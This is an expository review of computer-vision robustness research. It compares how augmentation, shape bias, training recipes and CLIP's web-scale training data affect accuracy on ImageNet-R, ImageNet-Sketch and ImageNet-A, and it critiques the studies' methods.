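An early version of Taori and colleagues' paper concluded that data augmentation helps little with natural distribution shifts, meaning test images that nobody has altered, even when it helps with artificial noise and blur. Hendrycks and colleagues disputed this in the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, whose renditions are natural in this sense because people made and posted them for their own reasons. DeepAugment and AugMix together improved ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R with almost no change in its ordinary accuracy,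 so augmentation can lift a model above the trend.

They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that had helped with artificially damaged images also helped with these, and the combined augmentation lowered ResNet-50's error rate from 58.7% to 51.7%.

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to the later version of their study and confirmed the gain. The ResNet-50 with both augmentation methods had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, and the larger ResNeXt-101 had 11.2. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. The two groups therefore agree about the measurements, though they had disagreed about what natural shifts in general are like. Augmentation helps on some natural shifts and not on others.

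The result also depends on which models are included. Across all models outside the standard group, effective robustness to artificial damage had a correlation of 0.35 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Among those that used augmentation or other non-adversarial robustness methods, the correlation was 0.76. For ImageNet-A, the correlation across all models outside the standard group was 0.02.

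### Which methods helped on which set

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared four kinds of change to a network on several test sets. The table gives accuracy, not error. Self-attention here means an extra module that helps a CNN relate distant parts of an image.

| Network | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 2.2% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| with self-attention | 36.8% | 6.9% |
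| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 37.2% | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3% | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 42.5% | 10.2% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 52.1% | 11.5% |

Augmentation helped a lot on ImageNet-R and hardly at all on ImageNet-A, while self-attention and ImageNet-21K pretraining showed the opposite pattern. Larger networks did better on both. In ResNet-152, a different self-attention module raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 6.1% to 9.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 41.3% to 40.0%.

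Part of this pattern depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or in odds. ResNet-50 starts near zero on ImageNet-A because of the filtering, and improvements add few percentage points until a model's accuracy is well above zero. An alternative is to compare odds, the number of right answers per wrong answer, as the logit scale does. For ResNet-50, augmentation multiplied the odds by 1.6 on ImageNet-R and by 1.8 on ImageNet-A, so by this measure it helped slightly more on ImageNet-A.

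ResNeXt-101 gives a better comparison because its accuracy on ImageNet-A starts at 10.2%. Augmentation multiplied its odds of a correct classification by about 1.5 on ImageNet-R and 1.1 on ImageNet-A, so the original pattern holds for this model. ImageNet-21K pretraining multiplied ResNet-50's odds by 5.7 on ImageNet-A and by 1.05 on ImageNet-R, a difference that is also too large to be an effect of the measurement scale.

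These results suggest that the three sets don't all measure the same ability. Augmentation changes how surfaces look, which also differs between photographs and renditions. ImageNet-A's photographs have ordinary surfaces but small objects and cluttered scenes, where a network might benefit more from relating distant parts of the picture or from having seen more kinds of objects. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

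None of the four changes helped on every test. Hendrycks and colleagues used one set of clothing photographs that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. On this set, no method was much more accurate than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Published models often differ in architecture, data and training at once. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper removed two of these differences by testing 48 networks that all have the ResNet-50 architecture and trained on no images from outside ImageNet. The networks differ only in how they were trained:

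- 15 come from one series of adversarial training, with strengths from zero upwards.
- 12 used some form of data augmentation.
- 10 used newer training recipes.
- 6 first learned without class labels, by comparing differently altered versions of photographs.
- 3 used stylized training.
- The other two are the original ResNet-50 and a network whose filters kept random weights.

Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test on the same computer system with the same image processing, because they had found that some published scores came from inconsistent processing. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the networks' shape bias on the cue-conflict images with their accuracy on other tests. This correlation is 1 if two measures rank the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

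Among these training methods, shape bias fell as accuracy on ordinary photographs rose, with no clear exceptions. The pattern need not hold for other methods. One of Lu and colleagues' developmental schedules raised both, though on a different collection of photographs.

Shape bias is more weakly related to accuracy on renditions and sketches. Outside the adversarial series, networks with a higher shape bias tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only moderate. Within the series, accuracy rose until shape bias reached around 50%, then fell.

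Even the moderate correlation may overstate how closely shape bias tracks accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, because Gavrikov and Keuper averaged these two sets with a third, a stylized version of ImageNet's validation photographs. The third set resembles the cue-conflict images, and scores on it vary far more, from about 30% to 91%, compared with 30% to 47% on ImageNet-R.

Four of the networks show that the measures are only loosely related. The ordinary network among them is the one from the adversarial training series with perturbation strength zero. It gives a fairer comparison on ImageNet-A than the original ResNet-50, which scores 0.03% there.

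| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8% | 35.8% | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| Stylized images only | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% | 2.4% |
| SwAV, which learns first without labels | 75.3% | 30.2% | 18.9% | 5.5% |
| Newer recipe (torchvision V2) | 80.3% | 41.6% | 28.4% | 16.7% |

The network with stylized training was 15.6 points worse than the ordinary one on photographs but better on renditions and sketches, which is decent evidence that something about this training helps with such images. But the newer recipe produced a network with a higher score on ImageNet-R and a shape bias of only 17%, compared with 21% for the original ResNet-50. A network can evidently get better at renditions without relying less on texture when shape and texture conflict. SwAV did better than ordinary training on ImageNet-A and worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch,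 with nearly the same standard ImageNet accuracy. This again suggests that ImageNet-A measures something different from the other two.

On ImageNet-A, only strongly texture-biased networks made clear gains. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the misleading cues in these photographs may have more to do with shape, so a network needs a certain amount of texture bias to overcome them. But texture bias alone wasn't enough. The most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, scored 10.4 points below the torchvision V2 network.

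A simpler explanation is that the newer recipes may have raised both accuracy and texture bias. Eight of the 48 networks scored above 8% on ImageNet-A. All eight used a newer recipe and had an ordinary accuracy above 79%, which no network from the other groups reached. ImageNet-A scores rise more steeply once ordinary accuracy passes ResNet-50's, so networks this accurate should score much higher whatever their texture bias.

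Gavrikov and Keuper also tested other biases. The first was how much of its accuracy a network keeps when it sees only the finest detail in a picture, which looks almost like noise to people. Networks with a little of this ability tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks, but networks with more of it showed no further improvement. The second was the range of detail sizes in which added noise disrupts recognition. Networks with a narrower range tended to do better on ordinary and damaged photographs, but the link with renditions was weak. No single bias predicted accuracy across all the tests, and a smaller comparison of vision transformers gave similar results.

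If shape bias and accuracy on renditions rise together, Gavrikov and Keuper's study can't show whether shape bias improves recognition or a training method changes both for separate reasons. The 48 networks also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because 15 of them differ only in the strength of one method. The study's significance test treats them as independent, so it makes the correlations look more certain than they are.

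The exceptions are more informative than the correlations, because a single network whose accuracy on renditions rises while its shape bias falls shows that accuracy can improve without a higher shape bias. It doesn't show that relying on texture is harmless, since the network might do even better if it relied on texture less.

### Separating style from shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues credited shape bias for the robustness that stylized training brings, but the variety of colours and patterns in stylized pictures could also explain it. Separating the two explanations takes an experiment that changes shape bias and style variety independently, because correlations across models can't do it. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, ran such an experiment for artificial damage such as noise, blur and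 fog.

To separate the effect of favouring shape from that of varying style, Mummadi and colleagues trained small ResNets on several kinds of picture from 20 ImageNet classes. An edge map shows only an object's contours, as white lines, so it favours shape without adding variety of style. A stylized edge map adds a painting's colours and brushwork to those contours. The researchers also blended stylized edge maps with the original photographs, which brings back the real textures. The networks then trained further on a mixture of these pictures and ordinary photographs, and all reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs.

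The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and how many by texture, and its average accuracy on damaged photographs across 15 kinds of damage.

| Extra training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
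| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on damaged photographs. Adding style to the edge maps raised that accuracy by 9.8 points. Blending in the photographs raised it by another 7.2 points, even though it more than halved the number of shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety of style produces the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

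Some of the advantage of stylized photographs may come from their greater weight in training. In the last stage, Mummadi and colleagues gave them full weight but gave the plain and stylized edge maps only a hundredth of the weight of ordinary photographs, because more weight reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The two kinds of edge maps had the same weight, however, so the difference between them supports the conclusion by itself.

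In another experiment, they kept all of an ordinary network's filters fixed and adjusted only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal responses. Adjusting these on stylized pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400, and adjusting them on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. The ordinary network therefore already had features useful for both kinds of picture, but gave them little weight. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks contain shape information that their answers don't reflect.

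These tests used corrupted photographs, so the result may not carry over to renditions. Noise and blur largely preserve an object's colours and proportions, while a cartoon changes both, so shape could matter more there. Mummadi and colleagues left that question for later work. Testing the edge-map network on ImageNet-Sketch wouldn't answer it cleanly, because the network was trained on edge maps, which look a lot like sketches.

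### Scores in 2025

The report on *DINOv3* (August 2025), an image network that learned without labels or captions, compares recent networks on all three sets. The researchers froze each network in the table below and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labelled training photographs. They chose the settings on ImageNet's validation photographs and then tested the same classifier on the other sets. The pictures were 448 or 512 pixels wide, about twice the usual width.

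| Image network | What it trained on | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Images with text | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | Images with text | 87.9% | 85.2% | 64.0% | 81.6% |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Outputs of other networks, including DINOv2 and CLIP | 88.0% | 83.8% | 67.1% | 81.3% |
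| AIMv2 | Images with text | 87.9% | 82.3% | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% |
| Web-DINO | Images alone | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Franca | Images alone, from public collections | 84.8% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 56.5% |

ViT-22B, which was trained on billions of labelled images, scored 94.3% on ImageNet-R and 83.8% on ImageNet-A. These scores come from a slightly different method, so they aren't directly comparable with the other models' scores.

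The strongest networks have mostly closed the accuracy gap that made these sets famous. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 classify renditions about as accurately as ResNet-50 classified ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. Perception Encoder's accuracy on ImageNet-A is close to the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students. Every linear classifier was trained on ImageNet photographs, so the improvement must come from the underlying networks, whose training data probably included many renditions.

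The sets still rank some networks differently. This can happen even with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both consist of non-photographic images. EVA-CLIP-18B and AIMv2 both have 87.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, but EVA-CLIP-18B is 2.9 points ahead on ImageNet-R, 7.1 points ahead on ImageNet-A and 3.1 points behind on ImageNet-Sketch.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch no longer separate the top three networks much, with scores spanning 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and 0.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-Sketch, a difference of about half a point could be due to chance, and an estimated 5% or so of the labels are wrong. Those wrong labels, and classes that are hard to tell apart in a drawing, may partly explain why all three networks score only about 72%.

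ImageNet-A separates the models better, with scores spanning 4.4 points. Those scores are also getting close to the highest achievable, because at least roughly 6% of the labels are wrong and even a perfect classifier would score at most about 94%.

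## Training-data experiments

The networks that now do best on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A were trained on datasets far larger than ImageNet. This pattern became apparent with CLIP in 2021. CLIP's scores suggested that earlier classifiers failed because they were trained on ImageNet, and that neural networks in general might not have this weakness. Researchers have since trained CLIP models on deliberately altered data to find out what training on web images contributes.

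### CLIP's first scores

CLIP's developers compared their best model with a ResNet-101 that is equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
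| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

On ImageNet-R, CLIP made less than a fifth as many mistakes as the ResNet-101. CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A is harder to interpret, because that set consists of photographs that a model closely related to the ResNet-101 got wrong. The CLIP model was also a large vision transformer with an input width of 336 pixels, which may help with small objects.

OpenAI's post announcing CLIP offers the explanation that a classifier trained on ImageNet can learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet. CLIP had no opportunity to learn such patterns because it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

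To test how training on ImageNet affects accuracy on other datasets, CLIP's developers trained a linear classifier on the model's output, using ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Among the other ImageNet-based test sets, only ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, showed a clear gain, of 5.8 points. Training on ImageNet therefore helped mainly with photographs collected in the same way.

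These losses are small, and the adapted model still scored about 84% on ImageNet-R. Most of its effective robustness disappeared because its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, and a model with the higher accuracy should do much better on the other sets too. Avoiding ImageNet's training photographs can't explain why CLIP recognises so many renditions.

The post also reports that CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test on which people score 99.75%. OpenAI gives this as an example of CLIP generalising poorly to images that its training data didn't cover.

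### Captions, objective or data source

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible reasons for its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the contrastive objective, which trains the network to match images with their captions.

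To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both a caption and an ImageNet label. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training photographs. A photograph labelled "drake", for example, had the title "Reflected Duck". They then trained the same ResNet-50 image network twice, once to match the photographs with their captions and once to predict their labels.

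Networks trained on the same images with and without captions fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted sets, so captions didn't make the networks more robust. Neither kind of network came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models.

These networks were weak, however. The best one trained on captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so a benefit that appears only with far more text might not have shown up. To check, Fang and colleagues replaced the untrained text network with OpenAI's, already trained on 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

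Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the web images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this set are more robust than networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers started with a network trained on these images alone with SimCLR, which needs no labels or captions. They then searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images that matched exactly one class, and trained the network further on those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The robustness evidently came from the images, since the first network had no language model.

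Prompts and the contrastive objective made little difference. In more than a hundred experiments with prompts, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs with contrastive objectives had little or no effective robustness. To assess the effect of training-set size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies, including one by Taori and colleagues, which found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

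The remaining explanation is the data source. Fang and colleagues call CLIP's training images more diverse than ImageNet's, but they compared whole collections, which differ in many ways, including subject matter, style and framing. Their experiments show that the source matters, but not which of its properties is responsible.

### Removing the closest matches

One possible property is that the web contains pictures much like the test images. Hendrycks and colleagues designed ImageNet-R to look unlike ImageNet's photographs, but the web can still contain images similar to those in ImageNet-R. CLIP's developers had searched their training data for duplicates of test images. Across 35 test collections, the median share of duplicated images was 2.2%, and the duplicates rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. But a model could also benefit from training images that are very similar to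 test images without being duplicates.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first checked whether models are more accurate on test images that closely match training images. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their CLIP embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. A model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69% of test sketches that had a near copy in the training data, but 35% of those whose closest match had a similarity of only 0.38. This correlation may not be causal, because sketches that appear all over the web may simply be clearer drawings.

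Their main experiment changed the training data. For ImageNet-Sketch it worked as follows:

1. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's training photographs.
2. For every test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and noted its similarity.
3. They deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that.
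4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

Suppose a test sketch of a goldfish has a similarity of 0.6 to the closest ImageNet image. The procedure deletes a web drawing of a goldfish whose similarity to the sketch is 0.8 and keeps a drawing of a shark whose similarity is 0.5. Afterwards, no training image is closer to the sketch than the closest ImageNet image.

The table shows the results for several test sets. All the models are ViT-B/32 vision transformers.

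| Deleted web images | Number deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% | 23.33% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% | 22.70% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% | 23.44% |
| Close to ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 68.85% | 50.25% | 72.44% | 22.99% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% | 22.15% |

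Deleting the closest matches lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 10.8% and on ImageNet-R by 4.8%, both as a share of the original accuracy. An ordinary ImageNet-trained network with about 68% accuracy on photographs would probably classify only about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP's lead over such a network on sketches was about 36 points before the deletion and 31 points after it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP must learn more general features from the scale and diversity of its data.

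This conclusion is weakened by the sketches that remain in the training data. The procedure removes sketches of the object being tested but leaves many of other things, such as the shark, so the model still trains on many images of pencil lines on white paper. The researchers acknowledged this, but they didn't try to remove all sketches because it was unclear what counts as one. For example, a photograph of a tattooed arm might or might not count.

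### CLIP trained on photographs alone

A year later, several of the same researchers attempted the removal they had avoided. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) studied domain contamination, which occurs when the training data contains images of the same kind as the test images, even if it contains none of the test images themselves.

Hendrycks and colleagues had raised the same doubt in 2020 about their network pretrained on Instagram images, so they set its score aside and judged the effect of pretraining using a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

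Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated photographs from renditions in four steps:

1. One researcher labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M, and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The rule depended on texture. Images that kept fine texture counted as natural, and images with simplified or flat texture counted as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand was ambiguous.
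2. They trained several image classifiers on the LAION labels and chose one to detect natural images and another to detect renditions.
3. They made both classifiers strict, so that 98% of the images each one accepted in a validation set were correct. The price was that each one rejected more than half of the images it should have accepted.
4. They ran the two classifiers on all of LAION-200M.

This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Nearly two thirds of LAION-200M was left out of both. Two more researchers relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original on 93% of them.

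The researchers then trained ViT-B/32 CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images. In the table, the photographic score is an average over five test sets, including ImageNet-A, and the rendition score is an average over seven, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. For the last column, they used the strict classifiers to keep only clear renditions in those seven sets.

| Training images | Photographic sets | Rendition sets | Clear renditions only |
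|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained on LAION-Natural, which contains no renditions, was little more than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample. The two models were almost equally accurate on photographs, so LAION-Natural isn't simply a worse dataset. Replacing about a quarter of its photographs with renditions closed the gap without reducing accuracy on photographs.

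The classifiers also showed that deleting every image close to the six test sets in the 2023 experiment had removed only about a quarter of LAION-200M's clear renditions. This may be why accuracy on sketches hardly fell. Clear renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M before the deletion and at least 6.4% after it, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

These percentages are deliberately low estimates. Of the 19,000 LAION images labelled by hand, 4,978 (26%) were renditions. If those images are representative, CLIP models that use LAION were trained on even more drawings and cartoons than the strict classifiers detected.

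The test sets also contained natural images. Of 1,000 hand-labelled images from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. ImageNet-Sketch had 49 natural images in 1,000. The automatic procedure, with its ordinary settings, classified about 10% of ImageNet-R as natural, but the hand labels are probably more reliable. Photographs in a rendition test favour a model trained on photographs, and as expected, removing them widened the gap between the models, from 18.7 to 21.8 points. The choice of remaining images may explain some of this increase, because the strict filter kept only 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images and probably kept a disproportionate share of those that look least like photographs.

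### Testing the conclusion

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that domain contamination contributes substantially to CLIP's performance on renditions. The replacement experiment is strong evidence for this because it changes a known part of the training data while keeping the network, the objective and the number of images fixed. They also make the stronger claim that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of generalisation, which depends on how far the result extends.

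The available evidence suggests that a larger model trained on more photographs still wouldn't recognise drawings as well as one that had trained on them. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, and the accuracy of the photograph-trained models stayed at about the same fraction of the other models' accuracy. But they didn't vary the size of the network, and OpenAI's best CLIP model was much larger than a ViT-B/32. OpenAI also trained CLIP on 400 million images, seven times as many as LAION-Natural contains.

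The random sample differs from LAION-Natural in its many ambiguous images, such as collages and photographs with large drawn elements, as well as in its clear renditions. Adding 13 or 16 million clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy, but clear renditions then made up at least 23% of the training data, compared with the roughly 8% that the strict classifiers found in the random sample. The ambiguous images may well have helped the model trained on the random sample. The researchers also didn't balance the kinds of object across the training sets, so adding cartoons would also have increased the share of animals if web cartoons show animals more often than photographs do.

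Training on photographs still helps CLIP recognise renditions, though adding a rendition to the training data helps much more than adding another photograph. A model trained on LAION-Natural classified 22.0% of renditions correctly, even though many of the test sets have hundreds of classes. When renditions were added in steps, models that had started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

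Removing renditions from ImageNet itself made no significant difference. The researchers filtered its training set in a similar way and trained ResNet-50s on what remained. These models scored about the same as ones trained on random subsets of the same size, which is unsurprising, since ImageNet contains so few renditions.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that an existing CLIP model lost accuracy on the datasets least like ImageNet after extra training on ImageNet, and describes this as consistent with domain contamination. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that trains a model from scratch, because extra training can also make a network lose general skills.

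### Can sketches of cats help with sketches of dogs?

A CLIP model trained on the 2023 pruned data had few sketches similar to the test images but many sketches of other things. It may have learned from photographs what a goldfish looks like and from sketches of sharks how drawings relate to objects, then combined the two to recognise sketches of goldfish, an ability called compositional generalisation.

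In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this by controlling which classes appeared in which style. They trained small CLIP models on photographs of every class, mostly the captioned ImageNet photographs from Fang and colleagues. They added images from DomainNet, which shows the same classes as photographs, sketches, clip art, paintings, infographics and very simple doodles. They kept the total number of training images similar and always tested on sketches of the same group of classes.

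| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| The other four styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The other four styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The other four styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The other four styles and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

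Training on sketches of the test classes gave the best result, 24.8 points above training on photographs alone. Training on the other four styles, with no DomainNet sketches, gave 43% of that gain, and adding sketches of unrelated classes raised this to 70%. Much of the benefit of training on renditions therefore doesn't require sketches of the test classes.

Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes to the training data didn't help at all, although sketches from outside DomainNet did. Kempf and colleagues suspect a shortcut. If the training data contain sketches of cats but not of dogs, being a sketch is itself evidence for "cat" and against "dog". This spurious correlation between style and class misleads the model when it has to choose between the two. The shortcut does no harm when the sketches show only classes that are not among the possible answers. However, the sketches from outside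 DomainNet also came from a different collection, ImageNet-Sketch, so their classes may not be the only reason they helped.

These results suggest a compromise between the two earlier conclusions. The 2023 model may have generalised to new combinations of object and style, a possibility its designers left open, but if so, it could do this because millions of renditions remained in its training data. Kempf and colleagues propose this reading, though they add that other factors could be involved. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of concepts that never occur together in its training data, and reports that its success depends predictably on how often the separate concepts occur there.

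Kempf and colleagues also found that CLIP models did better than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures of styles, possibly because captions contain more information than labels. Fang and colleagues, however, found that captions made no difference to robustness. Captions may help only when the training images already include several styles, but the two groups used different data and neither tested this.

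All of these models are small. The pattern was the same for training sets ranging from about 0.5 million to 10 million images.

### Unfamiliar pictures or missing texture?

Models trained without renditions do badly on renditions, and adding renditions to the training data mostly fixes this. This supports the view that low scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch come largely from unfamiliarity with such pictures. But it doesn't rule out texture bias. Mayilvahanan and colleagues defined renditions by their simplified texture, so removing them from the training data also removed almost every image in which the model had to recognise an object without its texture.

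Adding drawings to the training data would help whether the model was unfamiliar with pencil lines or had never learned to use outlines. Two tests would help to separate these explanations. The first is to compare the shape bias of a model trained on LAION-Natural with that of a model trained on the mixture. The second is to smooth away the texture of ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy each model loses.

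Kempf and colleagues' doodle experiment partly tests whether training on pictures that lack texture teaches a model to use shape in general. A model trained on photographs, several other styles and doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes. The second figure should have been much higher if the model had learned a general habit of using shape. The researchers also found that the model processed doodles partly separately, with fewer important units shared with other styles. It seems to have learned these doodles as a special case.

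By contrast, adding sketches of classes outside DomainNet raised accuracy by 7.6 points when the other training images were all photographs, and by 6.8 points when they also included the other four styles. Some of what a model learns about recognising sketches therefore carries over from one object to another. This could be greater use of outlines or familiarity with pencil lines.

### ImageNet-A needs another explanation

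Domain contamination can't explain CLIP's high score on ImageNet-A. Only 7 of the 1,000 ImageNet-A images that Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled were renditions. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet taken together, CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as those trained on LAION-200M. Whatever helps CLIP on these photographs must therefore also be present in web photographs. Deleting the web images most similar to ImageNet-A lowered accuracy on it by only about a third of a percentage point, so close matches don't explain the score either.

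The source of the data still matters a lot. The 2023 study lists two CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 design, one trained on OpenAI's 400 million images and the other on LAION-400M. Their ImageNet accuracies are 63.4% and 62.9%. OpenAI's model is almost 10 points better on ImageNet-A, at 31.4% compared with 21.6%, but 4 points worse on ImageNet-R and 7 points worse on ImageNet-Sketch. Evidently, a training set that leads to higher accuracy on difficult photographs can lead to lower accuracy on drawings. OpenAI hasn't released its training set, so outside researchers can't examine it for the reason.

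CLIP's ImageNet-A score depends heavily on the particular model. In the same comparison, the best CLIP model scored 77.1%, more than twice the score of the ViT-B/32 that OpenAI also trained on its own data. The best model is larger, takes higher-resolution images and divides them into patches 14 pixels wide instead of 32. All three differences could help it recognise the small objects common in ImageNet-A.

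## Whether the scores predict performance in real use

For most users, scores on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A matter only if they predict accuracy on other images, such as photographs of shops, household goods or diseased leaves. Researchers have looked for such a link in two ways. Some test a trained classifier on photographs from a new country, camera or angle. Others retrain classifiers for a new task and check whether the models that do best on ImageNet also do best on that task. Most of these studies compare performance on real tasks with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about the three test sets.

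### Shopfronts and clothing

Hendrycks and colleagues published two other datasets alongside ImageNet-R, in which textures stay natural and something else changes. In the StreetView shopfront set, the network classified businesses into 20 types. The 200,000 training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Four test sets of 10,000 pictures each differed from the training pictures in one respect.

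Of the changes in country, camera and year, only country had much effect on ResNet-50. Its error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7% on French shops, but only to 28.6% with the old camera, 27.7% for 2017 and 28.3% for 2018.

Augmentation barely narrowed the gap between France and North America, which was 29.5 points with standard training and between 28.6 and 29.4 points with the four augmentation methods. Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each version of the shopfront pictures for only 30 days, so they tested only augmentation. A larger network or more pretraining might have done better. They suggest French architecture and shop design as the likely cause of the gap, but the language of most signs changes too, and the pictures can't be used to separate the two effects.

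The second dataset shows clothing. The network has to list every garment in a picture and is scored by mean average precision. The 48,000 training photographs show garments that are medium-sized, partly hidden, seen from the side or back, and not zoomed in. Each of eight test sets changes one of these properties. ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on new photographs with the same properties as the training ones and averaged 55.1 across the eight test sets. It scored lowest on small garments (39.4) and heavily hidden ones (41.2).

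Some of the other scores are odd. Garments that were barely hidden scored 51.5, far below the partly hidden ones, and a medium zoom lowered the score much more (to 48.7) than a large one did (to 73.3). The test sets may therefore also differ in their mix of garments, which alone can change mean average precision.

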